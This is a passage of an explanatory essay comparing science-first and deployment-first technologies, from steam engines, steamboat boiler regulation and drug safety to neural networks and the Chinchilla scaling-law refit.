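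They counted a technology as adopted when it first arrived in a country, which can be long before it is widely used. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poorer countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. How soon the first telephone reached a country is therefore a poor guide to how long most of its people will wait for one.

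### Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two American agencies studied how much basic research had contributed to technology and reached opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. To find out what that money had produced, teams of specialists compared 20 weapon systems and other pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, with the equipment they replaced. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports that the teams traced the improvements to 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

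About 91 per cent of the events were research in technology and 9 per cent were research in science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in the journal Science in 1967 that just two events, or 0.3 per cent, came from *undirected* research, meaning research done to extend knowledge with no particular application in mind.

The scientific work that did matter often resembled what the final report called a "mop-up". Engineers were already using a technology with some success but did not understand in detail how it worked. Torpedo propellers were noisy, so researchers studied cavitation, the formation of bubbles in fast-moving water, and designers used the results to make quieter propellers. Similarly, unstable burning in rocket engines led to research on combustion. Both are small examples of deployment coming first, in an industry that employed many physicists.

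Research seems to have become useful sooner when an engineer was waiting for the answer. When scientists worked on an assigned problem, the median time from the scientific event to its use in a weapon's design was nine years. Undirected research could take 20 years or more. The comparison is valuable because both kinds of research went into the same group of weapons, but there were so few undirected events that the 20-year figure is very rough.

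The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering also found that developers often overestimated how much they already knew. The Lance missile went into development after assurances that the necessary science and technology were already available, yet about 41 per cent of its events came after development had started. The share for Minuteman II was 60 per cent. Measuring the lag only until engineers declared the technology ready would have missed much of the work.

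The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, traced five civilian innovations as far back as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites for computer memories, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying short-lived chemicals. About 70 per cent of the events it identified were *non-mission* research, motivated by the search for knowledge. About 20 per cent were research for a specific application and 10 per cent were development. Non-mission research peaked between 20 and 30 years before the innovation.

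Hindsight counted only contributions made after 1945, which gave it a span of about 20 years. Critics said that this explained the disagreement, and the figures from TRACES make it possible to check. Twenty years before an innovation, about 70 per cent of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38 per cent of the research for a specific application. Out of every 100 events, a 20-year limit would therefore have kept 21 of the 70 non-mission events, about 12 of the 20 applied ones and at most all 10 from development:

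non-mission share = 21 ÷ (21 + 12 + 10) ≈ 49 per cent

The shorter span would have reduced the share of basic research from 70 per cent to about half, which is still far above the 9 per cent that Hindsight found for all science and the 0.3 per cent it found for undirected science.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study's teams were trying to explain. The Hindsight teams looked for differences between a new weapon and its predecessor, so they didn't count any science that both used. The TRACES teams chose novel products, traced all the earlier work that led to them, and had considerable freedom in deciding what counted as non-mission research. Each agency also had an interest in the result. The Hindsight report itself accepts that the designers' uses of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law would far outnumber the recent events. Engineers improving a missile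 drew mostly on recent work aimed at their problems and took for granted theory that was often a century old.

### What inventors were waiting for

The length of a lag depends on what counts as its start and end. Crawford (2022), who writes about the history of technology, argues that people have only "waited" for an invention once it is technically possible and somebody will pay for it. The wait for flag signalling at sea began only when ships carried telescopes, because sailors needed them to read flags at a distance, even though the idea seems like one navies could have used centuries earlier. The wait also continues after a crude prototype is built. Early threshing machines broke down too often to be useful, and early light bulbs burned out too soon.

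By this standard, Crawford thinks a wait of several decades was normal in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and a wait of centuries before that. He could not immediately think of a gap that his model fails to explain. This is a weakness as well as a strength, because a historian who finds another missing ingredient can always measure the wait from a later date. His argument is still a useful warning against always measuring from the scientific result, which may be only one of several things an inventor needs.

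Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, examined these missing ingredients in 2026 by having an AI model estimate how much earlier people could have built each of 166 inventions. Missing technology held inventors back more often than missing scientific knowledge did.

The finding agrees with many of the individual histories. Babbage knew how to design a programmable computer but had only cogs and axles to build it from. Watt had his idea for the condenser in 1765, but his full-sized engines needed an accurate cylinder, which a better theory of heat would not have provided. They worked well only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore one.

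Nobody can test such estimates, though, because history can't be rerun without the missing part. A language model has learned from written histories, so it may repeat a popular explanation with more confidence than the evidence deserves. Those histories also describe how each invention turned out, and inventing it earlier will look easier to someone who has seen the finished design than it did to an inventor who had a hundred other designs to try. Agreement among historians who dated the same inventions independently would be stronger evidence.

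The division between science and technology is also hard to apply. The transistor needed very pure germanium, which counts as a missing material, but scientific research helped people learn to purify it. Bromberg attributes the laser's late arrival to physicists and electrical engineers knowing too little about each other's fields, an explanation that fits neither category well. A count also gives every invention the same weight, so technology could be the most common bottleneck even if science held back fewer but more important inventions.

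Potter's result, if right, suggests that earlier theory would have done little for most of the inventions on his list. But the few that depended on theory may have been impossible to start without it, so the result does not settle which order is faster.

### Is either order faster?

The table gives the five dates for the technologies in the preceding sections. Several are judgements, especially those for wide use.

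| Technology | Scientific result | Predictive theory | Working device | Usable product | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1643 | c. 1850 | c. 1690 | 1712 | c. 1830 |
| Electric power | 1831 | 1886 | 1832 | c. 1870 | c. 1919 |
| Radio | 1865 | 1865 | 1895 | c. 1900 | c. 1931 |
| Nuclear power | 1938 | 1939 | 1942 | 1954 | c. 1985 |
| Laser | 1917 | 1958 | 1960 | c. 1961 | 1980s |

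The steam engine's starting date marks Evangelista Torricelli's experiment on air pressure, and its first device is Papin's model. Electric power's theory date marks the Hopkinsons' method for designing dynamos, although Edison could already calculate his mains from older laws. The laser's theory date marks a paper in which Townes and Arthur Schawlow worked out the conditions for amplifying light.

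Steam counts here as widely used once it supplied about as much power to British industry as water did, electric motors once they provided half the power in American factories, and radio once half of American homes had a set. Nuclear plants supplied about 15 per cent of the world's electricity by the mid-1980s, though they never became its main source. Lasers reached ordinary households in compact disc players.

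The time from the scientific result to a working device was about 47 years for steam, 1 for electric power, 30 for radio, 4 for fission and 43 for the laser. Neither order was clearly faster, and choosing other reasonable dates changes the figures greatly. Radio took 30 years from Maxwell's theory but only 7 from Hertz's last experiments. Electric power took one year if a hand-cranked generator counts as a working device, and about 40 if the device had to be worth buying.

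The time from a usable product to wide use shows more of a pattern. It fell from about 118 years for steam to 49 for electric power, then to about 30 for radio and nuclear power and about 20 for the laser. The three theory-first technologies have the shortest lags, but they are also the three most recent products, and Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived sooner in general. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of theory on adoption from the effects of better transport, richer customers and larger companies.

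Fission went from scientific result to working device in four years, the fastest of the three theory-first technologies, but that speed is a misleading guide to what theory can do. The United States spent about $2 billion on its wartime bomb project and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Germany had the same basic physics, and Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission there, but after six years German physicists still hadn't built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction when the war ended. Their mistake about graphite and their much smaller programme help explain the difference.

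Nearly all these studies leave out failures, which would change the comparison further. Hindsight examined only weapons that the military had successfully developed, and a translation lag can be measured only for research that gets translated. Suppose physicists propose ten devices from sound theories. Three work after 10 years, and the other seven still do not work after 50. The average lag among the successes is 10 years, but it would be unwise to expect a new proposal to work in 10 years, or at all. The table omits fusion power because there is no date for a usable product.

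Failed deployment-first inventions are even harder to count. A physicist whose device does not work may publish a paper about it, but a mechanic in 1750 who spent three years on a useless pump probably left no record. The surviving histories therefore exaggerate the success of trial and error. Histories of science also exaggerate the success of theory, and nobody knows which exaggeration is larger.

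The technologies differ in difficulty too. Even a bad steam engine pumped some water, so mechanics could improve it without thermodynamics, but a nuclear pile that fell short of a chain reaction would have been useless to a customer. Nobody built a reactor by trial and error before nuclear physics, so we have no comparison for how long the one in Chicago took.

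## How the order affects accidents and hidden harms

An inefficient steam engine only wasted coal, but a bad boiler could kill everyone near it. American steamboats carried passengers above high-pressure boilers for decades before engineers agreed on why boilers exploded. Good records survive, so historians can study how much experience, research and law each improved the boats' safety.

### Boilers on the western rivers

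Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio needed engines powerful enough to drive them against the current and light enough to let them float in shallow water, so builders used high-pressure steam. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives boiler pressures of 50 to 125 pounds per square inch for the early western boats and more than 200 by the mid-1850s. Eastern boats with Watt-type engines used 4 to 8. A typical western boiler was a long cylinder of quarter-inch iron plate. A furnace heated it from below, and tubes called *flues* carried the hot gases back through the water inside.

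The first fatal explosion came in 1816, aboard the steamboat Washington in Ohio. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* counts 185 explosions on western waters over the next three decades and 45 in the rest of the country. The death toll is less certain. T. J. Haldeman, a steamboat captain, counted 2,563 dead between 1818 and 1848. The economist David Denault later put the toll at 2,221 for roughly the same period, and *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites the historian Louis Hunter's estimate of 3,270.

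Engineers had several explanations for boiler explosions. Some thought that hot iron broke water down into hydrogen and oxygen, which exploded. Others blamed electricity. According to the "flash theory", cold water turned to steam so quickly on red-hot iron that the boiler burst. An engineer who believed this might hesitate to add water when his boiler was running low.

The strength of a sound boiler was easier to calculate. Steam pressure stretches the wall of a cylinder with a stress of

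stress = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness)

A pressure of 200 pounds per square inch in a boiler 42 inches across with quarter-inch plates produces a stress of 200 × 42 ÷ 0.5, or 16,800 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron breaks at around 50,000 when cold, and a joint with a single row of rivets has a little more than half that strength. A new, well-made boiler should therefore have held. But an engineer could not use the formula to find out which boiler had bad iron, hidden rust or an overheated flue.

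Most explosions happened at or near landings. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat did, but the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water over the flues was normally about an inch deep, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. As the water boiled away, it exposed the iron, which overheated and weakened. River engineers knew that low water was dangerous, but according to Langlois and colleagues, they did not know why.

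### The Franklin Institute's experiments

In 1830 a boiler explosion aboard the steamboat Helen McGregor at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people, and Congress asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, at an estimated cost of $1,500. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for scientific research. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, led the work. His team built a small glass boiler, so they could watch the water inside, and a larger iron one. They burst other boilers in a quarry outside Philadelphia.

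They showed that water did not break down into explosive gas inside a boiler. When they injected water into very hot steam, the pressure fell, and adding more water lowered it further. They also burst a boiler by raising the pressure slowly, although western steamboat men believed that only a sudden increase could do it. Another team, under the chemist Walter Johnson, measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper. The results favoured the simple explanation that a boiler burst when the steam pressure exceeded what its iron, in its current condition, could bear.

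The findings spread slowly. The institute printed only 500 copies of its 1836 report, though it also published the findings in its journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000. The following year the Knoxville blew up at New Orleans. According to Haldeman, whose own boat was nearby, the Knoxville's engineer had declined to buy a pamphlet on explosions that day on the grounds that he understood his business.

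### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress did little with the institute's recommendations until April 1838, when the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, but Invention & Technology's figures imply more than 180. In July Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838). Owners had to get their boilers inspected every six months, but Congress gave the inspectors no standard to apply and made the owners pay them $5 a visit. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a damages suit, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay.

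Congress set a much clearer standard in the Steamboat Act of 1852. Every year inspectors had to fill a passenger boat's boilers with cold water and pump up the pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested it at 165. Because water barely compresses, a boiler that fails this test splits or leaks without exploding, so inspectors could safely find a weak boiler without knowing what had weakened it. Owners also had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, even when the boat was stopped, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control.

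### Whether regulation ended the danger

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke described how steamboat self-regulation failed and gave way to increasingly effective federal law. Opponents of regulation had argued that owners would protect their boats and crews would protect their own lives. A congressional committee replied that owners generally ran their boats through agents. Burke thought the mounting deaths showed that self-interest had failed.

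Langlois and colleagues tested this by comparing the accidents with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. The table groups their annual figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 5.3 | 43 | 54 | 433 |
| 1831–38 | 7.9 | 92 | 21 | 246 |
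| 1839–52 | 10.8 | 111 | 9.0 | 92 |
| 1853–60 | 5.9 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 |

The study's printed mileage for 1830 repeats a figure from 1828, so the first row uses the mileage implied by its accident rates.

Annual steamboat deaths more than doubled before the 1852 Act, but travel grew much faster, so the risk of death per mile fell by almost four fifths. By about 1850 many boats had glass water gauges, wrought-iron boiler ends and a pump, called a "doctor", that could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Ownership also became more concentrated, with groups of five or more owning 24 per cent of boats in 1830 but 14 per cent in 1860. An owner with a larger share had more reason to train and supervise the crew.

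To separate the effect of the law from this trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of the explosion rate, allowing for time, the age of the fleet and the number of people aboard. They found no significant effect from the 1838 Act. The coefficient for the 1852 Act was −1.049, which means that explosions per mile were about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict (e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35).

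They also projected the earlier pattern forward, which gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853, when the actual rate was 2.2. By 1860 the projection had fallen to 3.7, and the actual rate was still 2.2. Multiplied by the miles travelled, the projections come to about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with 47 that occurred. The Act therefore seems to have brought a large improvement early, some of which would have come later without it.

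The size of that effect is uncertain because there are only eight years of data after the Act, and the better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time. But the timing favours the Act as the cause, because Langlois and colleagues found no significant change when they tested for one in 1848 or 1850 instead.

They also suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. The evidence for this is weaker, because their equations include no measure of research, the risk was already falling before the institute reported, and most river engineers probably never saw the report. The effects of research and regulation are also hard to separate, because Congress drew on the research when it wrote the laws.

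The institute had studied metal alloys that melt when a boiler overheats and so give warning or release steam. The inventor Cadwallader Evans applied this research in a "safety guard", which the Treasury had installed on hundreds of boats by 1855. Bernhardt says the guard apparently did not work well. Engineers called it a "humbug", and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

Explosions continued after both Acts. In 1865 the Sultana blew up on the Mississippi, killing at least 1,500 people. Design World attributes the disaster partly to water splashing onto overheated metal, an explanation close to the old flash theory. The Acts did not cover boilers on land. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reported that 170 boilers had exploded in the United States the previous year, killing 259 people, and that sawmills and other woodworking mills had the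 most explosions.

### Harms that take years to appear

Engineers argued about why boilers exploded, but nobody doubted that the explosions had killed the victims. With X-rays, it could take decades to establish even that the exposure had caused the deaths.

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and doctors were using them early the next year. Physicists did not show until 1912 that X-rays were waves like light, only much shorter. So although X-rays came from academic physics, they became a deployment-first technology. Users soon reported burns and hair loss. In 1896 the American engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately held a finger close to an X-ray tube, and days later the finger swelled and blistered. Cancer took longer to appear. Clarence Dally, who worked on X-rays for Edison, developed it after years of exposure and died in 1904. In 1944, H. C. March reported that leukaemia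 caused about ten times as large a share of deaths among American radiologists as among other doctors.

The risk to patients was harder to see. In 1956 the British physician Alice Stewart reported that mothers of children who had died of cancer were about twice as likely as other mothers to have had an abdominal X-ray during pregnancy. Later studies estimated that the X-rays raised the child's risk by about 40 per cent. Suppose one child in 2,000 would die of cancer anyway. An obstetrician who X-rayed 1,000 pregnant women would then expect 0.7 deaths among their children instead of 0.5. The deaths would come years later, usually under another doctor's care. No obstetrician could have noticed this difference from experience, but Stewart detected it by comparing hundreds of families.

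People can understand how a device works and still lack the theory that would predict its harm. A better theory of X-rays would not have been enough to predict their danger, because the danger depends on what they do to living cells. Hermann Muller did not show that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies until 1927, after three decades of medical use.

The harm from thalidomide appeared sooner, but the drug spread quickly. The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957. Rodents survived enormous doses, so the company promoted it as exceptionally safe, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea. If a woman took it between about three and five weeks after conception, it could prevent her baby's limbs from forming properly. Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked the drug to birth defects in 1961, and Grünenthal withdrew it that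 November. By most estimates it had harmed more than 10,000 children.

Doctors noticed partly because such limb defects are normally very rare. If the drug had caused the same number of extra cases of a common condition, it might have stayed on sale much longer. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve thalidomide because she thought the evidence of its safety was inadequate. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but her refusal kept it off the American market, and few American children were affected.

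### Safe treatments without an explanation

Doctors can make a treatment safer without knowing how it works. Surgeons began using ether in 1846 and chloroform in 1847. In January 1848 Hannah Greener, aged 15, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform for an operation on her toe. The London doctor John Snow studied fifty deaths under chloroform, measured how much vapour air could hold at different temperatures, and designed inhalers that gave better control of the dose.

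In 1954 Henry Beecher and Donald Todd reported that anaesthesia had caused or contributed to about one death per 1,560 operations, based on nearly 600,000 operations in ten American hospitals. Recent estimates for healthy patients in rich countries are around one in 100,000 or lower, though researchers define such deaths in different ways. Better drugs, training and monitoring account for much of the improvement. Scientists still cannot fully explain how anaesthetics remove consciousness.

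Anaesthetists can learn quickly because they watch each patient, see most effects within minutes and can usually stop giving the drug. They found it much harder to learn about the risk from halothane, an anaesthetic introduced in 1956 that occasionally caused liver failure days after an operation. To judge that risk, American researchers reviewed the records of about 850,000 operations.

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane explained how it reduces pain and inflammation. By then doctors knew from experience which doses were useful and that aspirin could make the stomach bleed. Even after Vane's discovery, they had to compare patients to find some of its effects. In the early 1980s American studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver of children recovering from influenza or chickenpox. Health authorities warned parents, and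 the number of cases reported in the United States fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year between 1987 and 1993.

Trials also revealed a new benefit. In the ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, researchers gave aspirin or a placebo to 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 9.4 per cent of those on aspirin died of heart attacks, strokes or related causes, compared with 11.8 per cent of the others. Vane's work had given doctors a reason to expect some benefit, but they needed the trial to measure its size.

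### What calculation can foresee

Trial and error is useless against a danger that could destroy everyone at once. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, raised the possibility that a fission bomb might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the heat from this fusion could spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first nuclear test.

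The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to the air with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Nobody had good measurements of how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed a fusion rate far higher than seemed plausible. The losses were still greater at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at just over 100 billion degrees, where the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no fission bomb could heat the air nearly that much. Rough numbers were enough because the calculation only had to show that the gain stayed below the loss. The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

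Weapon designers made a serious mistake in a later calculation. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, codenamed Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. The fuel combined deuterium with two isotopes of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into helium and tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. They treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as almost inert, but overlooked what fast neutrons do to it:

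lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron

This reaction supplied extra tritium and released another neutron. The additional fusion produced more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. The wind and the size of the explosion both contributed to the fallout's spread. Besides immediate injuries, the test caused thyroid growths that began to appear among the islanders about nine years later.

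The designers of Castle Bravo left the lithium-7 reaction out of their calculation, though it was consistent with nuclear theory. A wider margin of error for the reactions they did include would not have revealed the omission. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compares Castle Bravo with the atmospheric calculation and argues that such calculations were not reliable enough to risk humanity's future on. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the atmospheric calculation, which only had to establish a limit, while Castle Bravo's designers were trying to predict a particular yield. But Ord is right that a calculation can look complete to the people who made it and still omit something important.

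### When people can learn from use

Learning from use is most tolerable when failures are visible, the damage from each is limited, people can reverse course, and use grows slowly. Steamboats met these conditions fairly well. Everyone could see an explosion, it usually killed dozens of people at most, and other owners could fit better pumps afterwards. Even so, only later passengers benefited from what people learned from the deaths. The failure of the 1858 Atlantic cable was easier to tolerate because it mainly cost investors money.

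Growth matters most when harm is slow to appear. If use grows steadily, the number of users multiplies during the delay by

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Travel on the western rivers doubled about every five years between 1825 and 1852. If a harm takes ten years to appear, use growing at that rate will have quadrupled by the time the first victims fall ill, while use that doubles every year will have grown 1,024-fold. Better monitoring can shorten the delay, and a regulator can restrict sales until the results come in.

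Some technologies are easier to reverse than others. Grünenthal could stop selling thalidomide, and doctors later used it safely for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, under strict rules to prevent exposure during pregnancy. Nobody could recall the fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test. If one failure could destroy everything, nobody would be left to learn from it, however obvious it was. In that case people have to rely on theory and on experiments too small to start the disaster, or decide not to go ahead.

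These conditions are hard to judge because people must do so before they know what the harm will be. In 1957 thalidomide seemed to be a sedative whose side effects would show up in the person taking it. Kelsey could see that the company had too little evidence to justify selling the drug to millions of people without predicting the actual harm.

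## Which came first in modern AI

Research on neural networks began with theorems, and for the first few decades the mathematics was ahead of any useful machine. Companies have used neural networks since the 1990s, but nobody yet has a theory for calculating what a new one will be able to do. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone could explain how it works.

### From a model neuron to ChatGPT

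In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an idealised nerve cell that adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. They proved that networks of these cells could carry out logical operations, but somebody had to choose every connection by hand. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published a way for such a cell to learn. His *perceptron* multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, and a simple rule changed the weights after every wrong answer. Mathematicians soon proved that the rule would find weights that gave the right answer for every example, if such weights existed.

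Often no suitable weights exist. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the perceptron's limits in 1969. One such limit, which can be proved without building a machine, is that a perceptron with two inputs cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t. The perceptron must stay silent when both inputs are off, so t has to be more than 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so a and b each have to be at least t. But then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the perceptron also fires when both are on.

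An extra layer of cells between input and output removes the limit, but Rosenblatt's rule could not train one. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation* could train such a network. This method, which others had worked out earlier, measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training that only ever reduces the error might get stuck where no small change in the weights helps, even if the error is still far above the lowest possible. They acknowledged this danger and reported that it rarely caused trouble, but they could not prove that it wouldn't.

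In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a network with one intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. He did not show how large it had to be, or whether training would find the right weights. Banks started using neural networks without those answers, and by 1998 a system that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed around one was reading several million cheques a day.

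Neural networks remained a minority interest until 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered one in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses allowed per photograph, their network missed the right category 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best rival. Its basic design dated from the 1980s. The main changes were 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors fast enough to train 60 million parameters in about six days. The team justified many details by trial. For example, they knew that the network's depth mattered because removing a middle layer made the results worse.

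Most of today's language models use the *transformer*, a design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. To process a word, a transformer calculates how relevant each other word in the passage is, then averages information from those words, weighted by relevance. This operation is called *attention*. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors. The inventors settled the details by changing one feature after another and measuring the result, much as Durand and Lesley had studied propellers. A version with a single attention calculation in each layer scored 0.9 points below the best version on a translation test, and versions with too many calculations also did worse. In 2020 one of the eight, Noam Shazeer, found that some new versions of another component improved the results. He offered no explanation and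 attributed their success to "divine benevolence". Many later language models use one of these versions.

The idea of measuring language by how well one can predict it goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* that no theory in the next seventy years predicted that a program trained to guess the next word would also learn to reason and converse. Researchers found this out by training larger models. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

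In modern AI, use came first. At every stage, its builders had sound mathematics for working out what a network could represent or which way to adjust the weights, but they had to train a network to find out what it would learn.

### Why learning theory gave no warning of success

A network *generalises* if it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Classical learning theory provides guarantees about this. Suppose training can choose among H possible settings of a network's parameters and has n examples to go on. The more settings there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the examples by luck. Leaving out a small term, the error rate on new examples will almost certainly exceed the error rate on the training examples by no more than

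√(ln H ÷ 2n)

If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, a network with P parameters has 2^(32P) possible settings, and ln H is about 22.2 × P. With 1,000 parameters and 1.2 million examples, the limit is √(22,200 ÷ 2.4 million), or about 0.10, so the network should do at most 10 percentage points worse on new photographs than on its training photographs. The ImageNet network of 2012 had 60 million parameters, so its limit is about 23.5, or 2,350 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a limit this high guarantees nothing about how the network will do on new photographs.

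The worthless guarantee didn't mean the network would fail, because the calculation covers the worst case for any data, and photographs are far from the worst case. Some theorists had also looked beyond the number of parameters. Peter Bartlett, for example, showed in 1998 that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. But many researchers took the classical results as advice to keep networks small, and nobody could have used those results to predict that a network with 50 parameters for every training photograph would win in 2012.

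In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs, and standard networks still learned every label. The networks were therefore large enough to memorise the whole collection, yet when trained on the correct labels, they also did well on new photographs. So a network's size alone cannot explain why it generalises. An explanation has to include the data and how training arrives at one of the many settings that fit them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note a widespread belief that training tends to produce simple solutions, but add that theorists have made this precise only in special cases.

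### A formula for the average error

Researchers could measure what they could not derive. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to experiments that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its computation. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published early examples in 2017, and Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set for language models in 2020. For a later version, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They fitted their results to the formula

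L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. For a single token the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to limited data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

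The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Since e^1.94 is about 7, Chinchilla should have been about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

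The formula helps a company divide its computation between model size and data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the same amount can train a large model on less data or a smaller one on more. On Kaplan's figures, a company with ten times the computation should make its model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2. DeepMind's earlier Gopher model had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computation and averaged 67.5 per cent on a test covering 57 subjects, more than 7 points better than Gopher. The researchers had used a pattern in smaller models to choose a better design for Chinchilla, which was over four times as large as any model they had measured.

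Kaplan's advice was wrong because of how his group measured results. They planned every training run for the same number of tokens and used readings from partway through to estimate the results of shorter runs. A run planned to be short from the start does better than those readings suggest, so they underestimated what a model could learn from less data. This contributed to their conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. For about two years, developers followed the advice and built models that were too large for their data. The Wright brothers were similarly misled by the constant for air pressure that they took from Smeaton.

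### Fitting the formula again

Hoffmann's group also made a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues noticed in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published coefficients did not match the rest of the study. The coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter for the best model of Chinchilla's scale, while Chinchilla itself was trained on 20, in line with the study's other two methods. The margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and the study had fewer than 500.

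Besiroglu's group did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fit was poor partly because its authors had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the data term about 13 per cent too large for a typical run. The original fitting program had also stopped before it found the best values, as one of the original authors later confirmed.

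| Model and coefficients | E | Loss due to size | Loss due to data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, 2022 values | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 values | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Gopher, 2024 values | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 values | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

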